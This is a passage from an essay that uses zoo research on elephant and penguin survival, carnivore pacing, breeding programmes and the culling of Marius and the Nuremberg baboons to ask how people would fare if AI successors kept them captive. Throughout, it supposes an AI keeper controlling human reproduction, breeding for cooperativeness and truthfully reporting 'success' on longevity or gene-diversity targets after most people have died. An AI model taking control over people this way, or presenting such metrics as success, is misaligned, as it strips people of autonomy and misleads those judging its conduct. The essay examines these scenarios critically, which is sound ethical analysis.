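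But animals that live longer in zoos are not always healthier. *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* compared 305 zoo penguins with 1,895 wild ones and found median survival ages of about 21 years in zoos and 13.5 in the wild. Yet the zoo birds aged faster, judging by chemical marks on their DNA that change with age. The German radio report *Königspinguine in Gefangenschaft leben länger, aber altern schneller*, from Deutschlandfunk Nova, explains that a 15-year-old zoo penguin is physically like a 20-year-old wild one, which the researchers attribute to constant food and too little exercise. Great apes also typically live longer in zoos than in the wild, but many are overweight. *Global Data From Great Ape Zoo Populations Confirm a High Prevalence* therefore recommends that zoos focus on keeping apes healthy rather than on extending their lives.

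### The dispute over elephants

The best-known evidence that captivity shortens lives comes from elephants. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) used records of more than 4,500 elephants to compare 786 females in European zoos between 1960 and 2005 with African elephants in Amboseli National Park in Kenya and Asian elephants working in the Burmese timber industry.

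| Females | Median lifespan in zoos (zoo-born) | Median lifespan in the comparison population |
|---|---|---|
| African | 16.9 years | 56.0 years, or 35.9 with deaths caused by people |
| Asian | 18.9 years | 41.7 years (captive-born timber elephants) |

The median of 16.9 years is very uncertain because the data were too sparse to set any upper limit on it, so the true median could have been a good deal higher. The evidence about adults is firmer. In 2005, the last year of the data, an adult African female in a zoo was 2.8 times as likely to die (plausible range 1.2 to 6.5) as one in Amboseli that faced only natural causes of death. Young African elephants died at similar rates in both places.

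In zoos, a female Asian elephant's first pregnancy had a 42 per cent chance of producing a calf that lived to its first birthday, compared with 83 per cent in the timber camps. People owned the timber elephants and put them to work, so this part of the study compares two kinds of captivity. It is good evidence that something was wrong with how zoos kept Asian elephants, but it cannot show that captivity itself was to blame.

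The authors also found that Asian elephants born in zoos died sooner as adults than those imported from the wild, which were typically about three years old when imported. Neither birth year nor whether the calf was its mother's first explained the difference, so the authors suspected that the damage happened before birth or in early infancy. They suggested stress, obesity or both as likely causes of zoo elephants' poor survival. Moving an Asian elephant between zoos also raised its risk of death for about four years. The earlier deaths of zoo-born elephants count against the argument that animals born in captivity lose nothing because they have never known freedom.

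Zoos have become better at keeping elephants alive. The Zoological Society of London, which runs two zoos, led a study of records of more than 3,000 zoo elephants, comparing 1960–1992 with 1992–2024 (ZSL, 2026). It found that life expectancy had risen by up to 21 per cent for females and up to 44 per cent for males. Zoo elephants now survived at least as well as the wild elephants of Amboseli and Samburu in Kenya and the timber elephants of Myanmar. *ZIMS in Research*, an account by Species360, the organisation that holds the records, links the gains to larger enclosures, softer floors, better veterinary care and more natural herds. *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship*, which follows North American and European zoos back to 1910, also found that survival had improved among adult African and Asian elephants.

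Chris Lewis works for Born Free, a charity that wants to end elephant keeping in the UK. In *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, he replies that zoo calves are still less likely to reach their first birthday than calves in the comparison populations, except among African males. He also objects that the figures for wild African elephants include deaths caused by people. In Clubb and colleagues' figures, including those deaths lowered the median lifespan in Amboseli by about 20 years.

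We should count deaths from poaching if we want to know whether a particular elephant would live longer in a zoo or in Kenya as it is now. If we want to know what captivity itself does to elephants, we should leave those deaths out, because they make captivity look better for elephants than it is. A similar problem would arise for people kept by AI, since a keeper that had made the world outside dangerous could truthfully report that people lived longer in captivity.

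Both sides agree that a long life does not show that an elephant is doing well. Lewis cites a 2021 report by the UK's Elephant Welfare Group, in which 74 per cent of the country's zoo elephants had foot problems and a third showed repetitive abnormal behaviour. Adult females lived in groups averaging 2.7, compared with 6 to 60 in the wild.

### Pacing and infant deaths in carnivores

Stereotypic behaviour, or stereotypy, is repetitive, hardly varies and has no apparent function. A pig in a crate may chew with no food in its mouth, a parrot may pluck out its feathers, and a bear may walk the same few metres for hours. *Incarcerating Animals and Egregious Losses of Freedoms* calls such behaviour "captivity-induced madness" and attributes it to brain damage from stress. Another possible explanation is that the animal is trying to do something, such as leave, and can't.

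Clubb and Mason (2003), in *Captivity effects on wide-ranging carnivores*, compared 33 species to find out why some fare much worse in captivity than others. The behavioural studies they reviewed covered about 300 captive animals, according to Science News' *Carnivores in Captivity*. Species that range widely in the wild paced more in captivity and lost more of their infants. Polar bears did worst, with 65 per cent of infants dying, according to CBS News. Clubb and Mason concluded that zoos should either fundamentally improve the way they keep wide-ranging carnivores or phase them out.

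Kroshko, Clubb and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypic route tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range*, replicated only half of this result. After adding another decade of behavioural studies, they again found that wide-ranging species paced more, but they could not reproduce the link between range and infant deaths, even with records of more than 25,000 births. They say they cannot tell whether the original link arose by chance or their own analysis missed a real effect.

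The researchers had also hoped to find out why wide-ranging animals pace. If frustration is the cause, animals caught as adults should pace more than those raised in captivity, because they know what they have lost. If captivity stunts the brain, animals raised in captivity should pace more. The researchers dropped the test because they knew the birthplace of only about 15 per cent of the animals.

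Species with large ranges also tend to be heavier and to travel further each day, and any of these traits might be what makes captivity hard for them. Bandeli and colleagues tested twelve possible explanations, using data on 456 pacing animals from 27 species and 13,518 zoo births from 42 species, though gaps in the data left fewer species in each analysis. The best predictor was how nomadic a species is. They measured this by dividing the distance an animal normally travels in a day (*d*) by the circumference of its yearly range, treated as a circle of area *A*, which gives *d* / 2√(π*A*).

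Dividing the distance an animal walks in a day by the distance around its range gives a ratio of 1.17 for the red fox and 0.04 for the giant panda. The panda's ratio is low, even though its range is small, because it uses a little of the range at a time and then moves on. In captivity, species with low ratios paced more and lost more of their young. The ratio accounted for 63 per cent of the variation between species in time spent pacing, or 44 per cent without the polar bear, while range size alone accounted for 18 per cent. The ratio accounted for only 13 per cent of the variation in first-year deaths.

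These percentages come from about twenty species each, so a few unusual species can shift them considerably. Without the polar bear, range size no longer had an independent effect on pacing, though the nomadic ratio still did. The analysis also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. Both this analysis and Kroshko and colleagues' counted only animals that already paced, so they show how badly pacing affects those animals but not how many animals pace. The absence of pacing also doesn't prove that an animal is content, because some animals, as Kroshko and colleagues point out, respond to stress by becoming inactive.

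Captivity affects some species more than others. Clubb and Mason name ring-tailed lemurs and snow leopards as animals that apparently thrive in it. Captive red foxes lose fewer than 26 per cent of their cubs in the first year, according to Bandeli and colleagues, while wild ones lose between 39 and 76 per cent. Polar bears lose about 52 per cent of their cubs in zoos and an estimated 45 per cent in the wild, although zoo bears face no hunger or predators. Roller, Müller and colleagues (2021) found in *The historical development of juvenile mortality and adult longevity in zoo-kept carnivores* that deaths among young carnivores in zoos fell between 1950 and 2019.

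### Space, novelty or control

Tidière and colleagues wondered whether zoo animals experience their enclosures as too little space or too little choice. If Bandeli and colleagues are right about nomadic species, neither a somewhat bigger enclosure nor a running wheel would solve the problem. Many zoos hide food or make animals work for it, but on average this reduces pacing by only about half.

Bandeli and colleagues suggest that a nomadic animal in captivity might also miss control, novelty and mental challenge. In the wild, it regularly decides when to leave a place and where to go next. A zoo could give it some control with the switches and showers already mentioned, or by connecting several enclosures and letting it choose between them. Moving animals between enclosures or changing the exhibit with the seasons could supply novelty, and training, puzzles or even mazes could supply mental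 challenge. Some zoos already try all three, but when Bandeli and colleagues wrote, nobody had worked out which was most effective.

The experiments on control described earlier provide only limited evidence about zoo animals. Seligman and Maier's dogs were trying to stop electric shocks, whereas a zoo animal is not usually trying to stop pain. The monkeys' use of their light switch does not show whether having it made them healthier or less likely to pace. Neither result shows how much control captive animals need, or whether small choices, such as a bear's choice to turn on a shower, can make up for the loss of large ones, such as whether to leave.

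The difference between the three suggestions would matter to people kept by an AI successor. The AI could provide endless novelty and difficult puzzles without giving up any power, and it would probably be very good at both. But it could give people control only by leaving some decisions to them. If they could decide only about lighting and food, they would be in much the same position as the bear.

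### Natural living for people

Biologists can describe how red foxes live in the wild, but natural living is much harder to define for people, who have lived by hunting, herding, farming and trade, in small bands and enormous cities.

One view of what is natural for people is that they should live as their distant ancestors did. An AI successor that took this view might put us back into hunting bands, without antibiotics or books. Some people might choose such a life, but for most it would be a disaster, and it would be odd to call it the proper way for them to live. Another view is that people should keep whatever way of life they had before the AI took over. This is kinder, but people's ways of life have always changed, mostly because people changed them. A keeper that preserved a town exactly as it was in 2026 would prevent its inhabitants from changing their way of life as every earlier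 generation had.

A better answer is that people characteristically work out how to live. This brings natural living close to what Cochrane calls autonomy, and it avoids Browning and Veit's objection because natural living is no longer valued for being natural. It also gives a test that does not depend on any one way of life, since we would ask what people were able to do as well as what they did. A woman who spends her whole life in one village may be flourishing, in the sense of living well by the standards that fit a human being, if she could have left and had some say in how the village was run. A woman in an AI's enclosure might follow the same routine and be just as healthy, but be unable to leave and have no say in how the enclosure was run. Her keeper could not use her medical records to show that she was flourishing, just as a zoo cannot use a polar bear's age to show that the bear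 is.

We cannot tell from the animal data how hard captivity would be for people. We live slowly, like elephants, which puts us among the animals that gain the fewest extra years from a zoo, although an AI with much better medicine than ours might change that. It is unclear whether we are nomadic in the relevant sense, since some people move every few years and others never do. The pattern in carnivores also may not hold for primates, our closer relatives. Kroshko and colleagues mention research on zoo primates in which the distance a species travels each day tended to predict pacing regardless of range size. In their own carnivore data, the effect of daily travel disappeared once they accounted for range size.

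## How breeding programmes manage births, moves and deaths

A zoo controls an animal's food and space. If the animal belongs to a captive-breeding programme, people also decide whether it has young, with which partner and in which city, and sometimes when it dies. They plan breeding across the whole population to keep it going and retain its genetic variety, so what happens to one animal depends a good deal on how many relatives it has.

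### From founders to pairings

Zoos were slow to adopt this kind of planning. Jamieson cites a 1979 study in which Katherine Ralls, Kristin Brugger and Jonathan Ballou compared infant deaths among inbred and other captive animals. In some species the inbred infants died six or seven times as often as the others, and in other species all the inbred infants died. Curators had largely missed the problem because they had not kept adequate records of breeding and health.

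A modern programme starts with a studbook, which records each animal's parents, birth, moves and death. The studbook traces the population back to its founders, the animals from the wild that still have living descendants in it. The founders limit the population's initial gene diversity, the share of the source population's genetic variation that it carries. With *n* unrelated founders, gene diversity starts at about 1 − 1/(2*n*), so ten founders carry 95 per cent and twenty carry 97.5 per cent.

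Each generation then loses a little more genetic variation by chance, because a parent passes on a random half of its genes to each offspring. One offspring preserves half of what the parent carried, two preserve three quarters on average, and four preserve nearly 94 per cent, but a fifth adds only about three percentage points. So managers prefer a few young from every animal to many from the best breeders.

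Breeding programmes calculate kinship to decide which animals should breed next. The kinship of two animals is the probability that a gene taken at random from one and the matching gene from the other are copies of the same gene in a shared ancestor. It is zero for unrelated animals, 1/16 for first cousins, 1/8 for half-siblings and 1/4 for full siblings. An animal's mean kinship is the average of its kinship with every living member of the population, itself included. An animal with low mean kinship has few relatives, so its genes are rare and it goes near the top of the breeding list.

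Managers try to pair an animal that carries rare genes with a partner whose genes are similarly rare. If they paired it with an animal from a common line, the offspring would carry both sets of genes, and managers could no longer spread the rare ones without also spreading the common ones. They also avoid pairing close relatives, and they consider age, health, temperament and the length of the journey needed to bring the animals together.

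In European zoos, a coordinator for each managed species oversees births, moves and deaths centrally. Nuremberg Zoo's *Baboon Population Management* (2025) explains that zoos exchange animals, breed them or stop breeding them on the coordinator's recommendation. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Copenhagen Zoo kills healthy giraffe, sparking controversy*, a Copenhagen Zoo spokesman said that members of the European Association of Zoos and Aquaria (EAZA) do not own their animals but govern them, and can't sell them to outsiders who do not follow the same rules. Deaths among recently transferred Asian elephants suggest that moves can harm animals.

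If the coordinator does not want an animal to breed, its keepers can house the sexes apart or use contraceptives. But nobody can choose how many males and females will be born, and some animals, which zoos call surplus, turn out to have no place in the plan.

### The 90 per cent target

Most programmes aim to retain 90 per cent of gene diversity. Soulé and colleagues proposed this target in 1986 for a 200-year period, which many programmes later shortened to 100 years. There is no biological threshold at 90 per cent. Gene diversity equals one minus the population's average mean kinship, so a programme that only just met the target would end with an average kinship of 0.10. Two of its animals would typically be more closely related than first cousins and slightly less closely related than half-siblings.

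The standard formula for the loss after founding is:

share retained = (1 − 1/(2*Ne*))^*t*

Here *t* is the number of generations and *Ne* is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one. In the idealised population, chance alone determines which animals become parents. Real populations usually lose variation faster than idealised ones of the same size, because some animals never breed and others have many young. If one male fathers all the young of ten females, the effective size of that group of eleven is less than four.

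Zoos find the target hard to meet. William Conway, one of the scientists who proposed it, wrote a quarter of a century later that zoos exhibit many rare species but sustain few of them for long. In *Buying time for wild animals with zoos*, he also notes that zoos have little room for animals and would have to concentrate their breeding much more sharply. Powell (2018) urges zoos to draw up a "Promise List" of species they can commit to keeping in genetically healthy populations for the long term. Zoos would need such a list only if they could not make the same promise about most of their animals.

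### The same target for people

If AI successors applied this standard to people, they would need to retain 90 per cent of gene diversity for 200 years, or eight generations of 25 years. This would require an effective population size of about 38, assuming no diversity was lost at founding. If the effective size were 0.3 of the headcount, about 127 people would be enough.

| Period | Average age at parenthood | Generations | Effective size needed | People needed at a ratio of 0.3 |
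|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 25 | 8 | 38 | 127 |
| 100 years | 25 | 4 | 19 | 64 |
| 200 years | 36 | 5.6 | 27 | 89 |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates of how many people humanity needs to survive. They leave out epidemics, accidents and runs of bad luck, any of which could wipe out a group of 64.

The ratio of 0.3 is an assumption, but a rough calculation supports it. In a population of constant size whose members live for about 80 years and become parents at 25 on average, the births of one generation amount to 25/80 of the headcount, or 31 per cent. The effective size would be about equal to that number of births if family sizes varied only by chance, and smaller if a few people had very large families and many had none. At a ratio of 0.1, the keeper would need about 382 people for 200 years. If every person had exactly two children, the ratio would roughly double and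 the keeper would need just over 60.

The last row of the table shows that fewer people are needed if they have children later, because fewer generations pass in 200 years and there are fewer chances to lose genes. A keeper that wanted to keep as few people as possible would therefore have a reason to control when they had children as well as how many. With room for a million people, a keeper could easily meet the target while leaving both decisions to them.

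If all but 127 of the more than eight billion people alive today died, the survivors could still meet the target for two centuries. Even fifty unrelated survivors would at first carry about 99 per cent of humanity's gene diversity, because the measure depends mainly on common genetic variants, and almost any few dozen people have most of those between them. The measure counts only genetic variation, so the death of everyone who spoke Portuguese would hardly affect it, provided that some people elsewhere carried similar genes. A keeper could therefore report complete success by the zoo standard after almost everyone had died and nearly every language, friendship and unfinished piece of work had been lost.

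### A crew for a 6,300-year voyage

Researchers who study space travel have also asked how few people could sustain a population, though not with an AI keeper in mind. *Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) simulates a voyage to Proxima Centauri b, the nearest known planet outside the solar system. The voyage would take 6,300 years at the assumed speed. The computer program goes through the ship's population year by year, using chance to determine who dies, which eligible men and women form pairs and which pairs have a child.

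The first rules tested came from the anthropologist John Moore. Women would have two children on average, and only late in their fertile years. Under these rules, a crew of 150 died out after about a tenth of the voyage, and a crew of 14,000 lasted only until about year 1300 of the voyage. Two children per woman were too few to make up for infertility and early deaths, but a higher fixed number would eventually have overcrowded the ship.

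Marin and Beluffi made the birth rule depend on an annual count of the people on the ship. Below 450, women may have three children on average. Once the count reaches 450, nobody may conceive until deaths make room. Women who are already pregnant may give birth, because forced abortions would be immoral and cause unrest. People may have children only between the ages of 32 and 40, and relatives may not have children together. Under these rules, a starting crew of 50 completed the voyage about half the time, and Marin and Beluffi conclude that a starting crew of 98 is enough to make success practically certain.

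Their 98 is close to the 127 in the zoo calculation and not far from the 150 to 180 people Moore thought a 200-year voyage would need, according to *HERITAGE* (2017), Marin's earlier paper on the program. The agreement is largely a coincidence, because the 98 are a starting crew whose descendants fill the ship, while the 127 are a population that stays the same size throughout.

The two calculations also differ in how they treat genetic drift, the random loss of genes from one generation to the next. The zoo formula measures it, but Marin and Beluffi acknowledge that their program leaves it out and that their figure is therefore a lower limit. For a ship carrying 450 people, with an effective population size of 0.3 times that number and a generation length of 36 years, the formula implies that only about half of the gene diversity would remain on arrival.

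The ban on inbreeding also can't be as strict as it sounds. Everyone's family tree has 128 places seven generations back, but the original crew had only 98 people, so at least one of them must appear more than once. After a few centuries everyone on board would be some kind of cousin, so the ban could apply only to fairly close relatives. Cameron Smith, an anthropologist who gave more weight to genetic diversity, estimated that the crew would need 14,000 to 44,000 people.

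Marin and Beluffi consider another way to save space. Laboratories can maintain a varied colony from very few animals by moving each line's males to the next line's females in a fixed rotation. Marin and Beluffi reject this for people as morally questionable. Yet a zoo coordinator who assigns a mate to every animal does something very similar, and couples on the ship would still need permission to conceive. The ship's rules restrict people less than a zoo's rules restrict animals, but only because a population that will grow to 450 allows somewhat more choice.

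### Marius

On 9 February 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy 18-month-old giraffe called Marius with a bolt gun. Smith (2014), in *Giraffe Killing at Copenhagen Zoo Sparks Global Outrage*, reports that staff then spent three hours showing a large crowd, including many children, how to butcher a giraffe, and fed the meat to the lions.

In a statement in MPR News' *Copenhagen Zoo euthanizes giraffe despite online protest* (2014), the zoo said it euthanized Marius because the breeding programme already had plenty of giraffes with his genes and its own herd had no place for him. It also said the European programme had agreed to his death. Scientific American's *Ethics at the Zoo* adds that he had a brother in an English zoo. In the programme's terms, Marius had a high mean kinship, so his death removed very little genetic diversity from the population.

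Other parks had offered to take Marius, with offers coming from Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands (Dell'Amore, 2014). One came from Yorkshire Wildlife Park, which had four male giraffes and room for a fifth. The Week's *Did Copenhagen Zoo have to kill Marius the giraffe?* reports that the park made its offer subject to the agreement of the European studbook keeper. The reason for this condition is that if Marius had taken the last place in Yorkshire, a giraffe with rarer genes could not have had it.

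Bengt Holst, Copenhagen Zoo's scientific director, called the need for the killing a "positive sign" that giraffes were breeding well, and told reporters that the zoo put down 20 to 30 animals a year in a similar way, according to The Copenhagen Post (2014). He compared the practice to culling in deer parks and said that contraceptives had unwanted side effects in giraffes. He thought it mattered most that the animals were healthy and had a good life, "whether this life is long or short".

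Critics thought the case showed what the zoo really valued. Stine Jensen, of a Danish organisation against animal suffering, called Marius a "waste product", as quoted in International Business Times. Morell (2014) remarks in an opinion piece, *Killing of Marius the Giraffe Exposes Myths About Zoos*, that Marius seemed to be worth more to the zoo dead than alive. Jamieson had made a more general complaint almost thirty years earlier. In species such as lions and zebras, a few males can father all the young a programme needs, so it will keep producing males that nobody wants. He wrote that a policy of saving the species no matter what sacrifices "the lower-case gorilla for the upper-case Gorilla" and treats animals as mere vehicles for their genes.

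### The Nuremberg baboons

Marius was killed partly for genetic reasons, but the immediate problem at Nuremberg Zoo in Germany was a lack of space. By July 2025 the zoo had 43 Guinea baboons in an enclosure meant for 25 adults and their young, and the crowded animals were fighting and biting each other more than wild baboons do. On 29 July the zoo killed twelve of them. Nuremberg Zoo (2025) reports that staff and outside scientists had drawn up decision trees to choose which animals would die, based on the group's balance of ages and sexes and whether a female was pregnant or nursing. The zoo fed most of the meat to its predators and gave tissue and bones to researchers.

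Nuremberg Zoo argues that German law requires zoos to help conserve species, and that a zoo doing so must keep a group breeding for decades in a fixed space, so it will sometimes have more animals than it can house. The zoo says it had given 16 baboons to two other zoos since 2011 and could find no more takers it considered suitable. It says it could not release the surplus baboons because their West African habitat is shrinking and no reintroduction project exists. It had already enlarged the enclosure in 2009, and it argues that doing so again would have postponed the problem and taken space from other threatened species.

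The zoo had also given females a contraceptive that should have been temporary, but it left them permanently infertile, and the zoo stopped using it in 2018. Treating males would have worked only if the zoo treated nearly all of them, since one fertile male can mate with every female. The zoo also argues that choosing partners, giving birth and rearing young are a large part of a baboon's social life. On this view, a group that breeds freely and has some members shot may live better than one that never has young. Since then, the zoo says, the group has become calmer.

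Pro Wildlife, a German animal protection group, filed a criminal complaint. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2025), its spokesperson Laura Zodrow called the killing avoidable and, in the group's view, unlawful. Animal rights groups said the zoo had created the problem by managing its breeding badly. German law forbids killing a vertebrate without reasonable cause, and no court has yet decided whether overcrowding in a breeding group counts as one. Rhein-Zeitung's *Hunderte Anzeigen* (2026) reported a year later that prosecutors had received nearly 800 complaints and were still investigating. The zoo continued to breed baboons. Nine had been born since the killings, and seven of those had died.

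Pro Wildlife also attacked the genetic justification. It counted 187 baboon births and no arrivals from outside in 35 years of the zoo's records. The zoo replied that related baboons had joined the group at some point but had not bred, and that the animals showed no sign of inherited disease. All of them descend from baboons caught in the wild in the 1940s. In 2026 the European programme was still working out a plan for exchanging Guinea baboons between zoos.

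This criticism is hard for the zoo to answer. A programme preserves gene diversity by spreading breeding across many lines and moving animals between groups, and Nuremberg had apparently done little of either. Its baboons may still carry genes that the other EAZA zoos lack, which would make them useful once exchanges begin. But the zoo justified keeping a breeding group, and then the deaths, by the group's value as a genetic reserve, and the quality of that reserve is doubtful. The zoo was overcrowded and may not have had any good options left by the summer of 2025, so the critics have a stronger case about its decisions in earlier years.

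### Whether planned killing is worse than birth control

Both zoos assume that a painless death does little harm to an animal that has lived well. They need this assumption because contraception also limits numbers, without killing. But the assumption is hard to reconcile with Holst's emphasis on a good life. If Marius's life was good, another twenty years would presumably have been good too. The zoo took those years from him, whereas a giraffe that is never conceived loses nothing.

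Holst could reply that the zoo has a fixed number of places, so when one giraffe dies, another can be born and live well in his place, and there is as much good giraffe life as before. This makes sense if we care only about the total, and the population does benefit, but the replacement does nothing for Marius. Holst's comparison with deer parks is more awkward for the public than for the zoo, since many of the people who protested about Marius eat animals that died younger and lived worse. The protesters may therefore be inconsistent, but this doesn't show that the killing was right.

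The choice would be easier for people in one way, because human contraception is mostly safe and reversible, people can decide to use it, and many have all the children they want without filling the space available. A keeper with good medicine could not claim, as Nuremberg did, that birth control had failed. If it killed healthy people because they had too many relatives in the population, it would be treating them merely as means to a genetic result. The Kantian principle that Stairs described rules this out, however painless the method.

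A keeper of people might well face the opposite problem, too few births. In many rich countries women now have fewer than two children on average, and Marin and Beluffi's first simulated crews died out with an average of two. A small human population that made its own decisions could dwindle even in comfort. A keeper committed to a population target would then have to persuade, bribe or force people to have more children. A woman who does not want a child has considered reasons, and the keeper would be asking her to give them up to meet the target. Zoos rarely face this objection, because nobody thinks that an animal might have such reasons for not wanting young.

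### Frozen cells

A keeper who cared only about genes could avoid all these difficulties by storing frozen tissue. Tissue banks keep sperm, eggs, embryos or skin cells in liquid nitrogen at about −196 °C, where they can remain usable for decades. In 2020 a domestic ferret gave birth to a clone of Willa, a black-footed ferret who had died in 1988. The Frozen Zoo in San Diego had kept some of Willa's cells. Because she had no living descendants, the clone brought back genes that the breeding programme had lost.

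Freezing eggs and sperm slows the loss of gene diversity in the same way as late parenthood, by lengthening the generations. If people used cells that had been frozen for decades, so that each generation lasted 100 years, only two generations would pass in 200 years. At the same ratio of 0.3, about 32 people, instead of 127, would then be enough to retain 90 per cent of gene diversity. If the keeper froze all the cells and nobody had children during those 200 years, no diversity would be lost to drift, and no living people would be needed to retain it.

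Zoos have practical reasons not to rely on this. For many species, nobody can yet turn frozen cells into a living animal, and where it is possible, a living female usually has to carry the young. Freezing cells also doesn't preserve what animals learn from each other. But these reasons would weaken as the technology improved, and AI successors might have much better technology than ours. They might not need the cells, since the genomes of all 127 people in the example would fit on a memory stick.

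So a wish to preserve human genetic information gives a keeper no lasting reason to keep anyone alive. This strengthens Jamieson's objection. As a vehicle for its genes, a gorilla in a breeding programme is expensive and fragile, so a zoo that keeps living gorillas must value something else about them. It might value the chance to return them to the wild, the visitors' pleasure, or the gorillas' own lives. Only the last gives the zoo a reason to care about the welfare of a gorilla with common genes.

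### Being maintained

A population is maintained, as the term is used here, when a keeper keeps its members alive and reproducing to meet a target the members did not set. The target may be a share of gene diversity, a headcount or a balance of ages and sexes. The giraffes at Copenhagen and the baboons at Nuremberg were maintained. Frozen cells are only stored, because they are not alive in the way a giraffe is.

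A maintained animal may be healthy and enjoy its life, and people maintained by a keeper might be content. But the keeper can meet the target either way, so good treatment depends on some other concern, such as the welfare rules that zoos follow alongside their breeding plans. Where those rules conflict with the breeding plan, as they did for Marius, an individual can die without setting back the programme.

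The starship is a useful test of the definition because its crew would live under much stricter rules about having children than most people do now. The original crew would not be maintained if they had agreed to those rules before leaving. Their great-grandchildren would never have agreed to them, and a computer would tell them each year whether they could conceive. They would be maintained under their ancestors' rules, even with no living keeper on board, unless they could meet and change the limit. If they could, they would be running their own population, even if they looked at the ship's supplies and voted to leave the limit at 450.

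## How captivity changes those born into it

Although breeding programmes try to change a population's genes as little as possible, the animals that carry those genes grow up and breed in captivity. Zoo breeding saved the Mongolian wild horse, or Przewalski's horse, from extinction, but Jamieson asked whether the captive horses were still Mongolian wild horses "in any but the thinnest biological sense".

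He reasoned that captive populations have little genetic variety, so their members differ a good deal from their wild relatives. The horse is an awkward example because it had no wild relatives left when he wrote. Frankham's *Genetic adaptation to captivity in species conservation programs* (2007) lists it among 25 animal species that survived in captivity after dying out in the wild.

A foal is a Mongolian wild horse by ancestry, but being one in a fuller sense also means running from wolves, finding water on a dry steppe and knowing how to behave in a herd. Horses inherit some of these abilities and learn the rest, and captivity can erode both. Since the 1990s conservationists have released captive-bred horses in Mongolia, and the horses have bred there, so the species evidently kept enough of these abilities to live outside zoos, at least with some help.

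### Genetic adaptation to captivity

Natural selection continues in captivity, but it favours different animals. A deer that bolts at every noise may outlive calmer deer where there are wolves, but in a pen it may injure itself on the fence while the calmer deer eat well and raise more young. Poor eyesight or a weak sense of direction matters much less to an animal that eats from a trough. Over generations, the population becomes easier to keep and loses traits it would need in the wild. Biologists call this genetic adaptation to captivity, and *Integrating evolution in the management of captive zoo populations* treats it as a form of unintended domestication.

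*Reproductive performance in houbara bustard* says that tame animals and prolific breeders are likely to do best in captivity. Captivity can also weaken animals' defences. Mallorcan midwife toads normally develop defences when predators are present, but this response had weakened in toads from families kept in captivity for more than eight generations, according to *Evolutionary principles guiding amphibian conservation*.

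Frankham proposed an equation for how far a population will adapt, which *Can sexual selection theory inform genetic management of captive populations?* uses to compare remedies. In its basic form, it is:

adaptation after *t* generations ≈ *S* × *h*² × [1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*t*−1)], where *r* = 1 − 1/(2*Ne*)

*S* is the strength of selection, *h*² is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences, and *Ne* is the effective population size. A population that loses variation adapts more slowly, because selection acts on variation. But a programme that meets the usual target for gene diversity loses very little. With an effective size of 38, the sum in brackets is about 7.6 after eight generations, compared with 8 if no variation were lost. A programme can therefore meet this target and still produce animals that are better suited to captivity with each generation.

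### Hatchery trout

Researchers have measured the effect most closely in steelhead, rainbow trout that migrate to sea and return to rivers to spawn. Hitoshi Araki, Becky Cooper and Michael Blouin published the best-known result, from the Hood River in Oregon, in *Science* in 2007. For five years, the hatchery there bred some young from two wild parents and others from one wild and one hatchery-bred parent. All the young grew up together in the hatchery before their release, and the researchers later used DNA to work out how many offspring each fish left when it spawned in the river.

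*On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the wild* reports that hatchery-raised fish with a hatchery-bred parent left only 55 to 60 per cent as many offspring as those without one. Both groups had spent the same time in the hatchery, so the difference must have come from their parents. Araki and his colleagues put the loss at roughly 40 per cent for each generation of captive breeding. The loss also extended to fish born in the wild. A project summary on CBFish, a website for fish projects in the Columbia Basin, reports that wild-born fish with two hatchery-bred parents averaged 37 per cent of the breeding success of fish with wild parents, while those with only one averaged 87 per cent.

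First-generation hatchery steelhead from the Hood River left 15 per cent fewer offspring than wild fish when they bred in the river, but nearly twice as many when they bred in the hatchery. If captivity had simply damaged them, they should have done badly in both places. Christie, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Heritable Genetic Effects Caused by a Single Generation of Captive Breeding*, suggest that hatcheries favour fast growth. Hatcheries give young steelhead plenty of rich food and release them all at one year old, whereas wild steelhead usually wait two years before going to sea. Bigger fish are more likely to survive at sea, so a hatchery fish that grows quickly in its first year has a large advantage.

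Christie and colleagues also bred steelhead from another Oregon river, the Siletz, and raised all the young in the same conditions. They found 385 genes that were more or less active in the young of two hatchery-bred parents than in the young of two wild ones, although the hatchery-bred parents had spent only their first year in captivity. The statistical support is modest, since chance alone would produce that many differences nearly 5 per cent of the time in their strictest test. They also can't tell whether selection caused the differences or the parents passed on changes in how their genes were switched on and off.

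Other programmes have done less harm. *Supportive breeding boosts natural population abundance with minimal negative impacts on fitness* followed Chinook salmon for 13 years and found little difference in breeding success between hatchery and wild fish, though in some years the study could have missed even a large difference. Berejikian and Van Doornik (2018), in *Increased natural reproduction and genetic diversity*, found 2.6 times as many steelhead nests in a river in the generation after a hatchery programme, while numbers in four comparison rivers held steady or fell. This shows that a population can gain overall from captive breeding, though not that each fish bred as well as a wild one.

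According to Frankham's review, the most effective remedy is to keep animals in captivity for as few generations as possible, but this is seldom practical. Managers can also split a captive population into several isolated groups and cross them before release. Giving every family the same number of young, which programmes already try to do for other reasons, slows adaptation to captivity. To Frankham's surprise, it did not make the animals better at living in the wild.

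People would probably adapt to captivity much more slowly than steelhead. A female steelhead lays thousands of eggs and nearly all the young die, so selection can change a population within a generation. People have few children, and under a competent keeper almost all of them would survive. Selection would depend mainly on who had children and how many. If an AI successor let cooperative people have larger families, it would be breeding for cooperativeness, to the extent that people inherit it, even if it meant only to reward good behaviour.

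### The song of the regent honeyeater

Animals also pass on behaviour that their genes do not carry. The regent honeyeater is a critically endangered Australian bird whose males learn a song in their first year and keep it for life. Young males cannot learn it from their fathers, who stop singing while raising chicks and later chase the young away, so they have to find other adult males to learn from. This became difficult as farming and forestry destroyed the birds' woodland and left a few hundred of them spread over an area about the size of Italy.

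Crates, Langmore and colleagues classified the songs of 146 wild male honeyeaters in *Loss of vocal culture and fitness costs in a critically endangered songbird* (2021). About 12 per cent sang only the song of another species, such as the noisy friarbird or the pied currawong, and 27 per cent in all did not sing the normal song of their region. These males were less likely to have a mate. Their songs may not be the reason, however, because they tended to live where honeyeaters, including females, were scarce.

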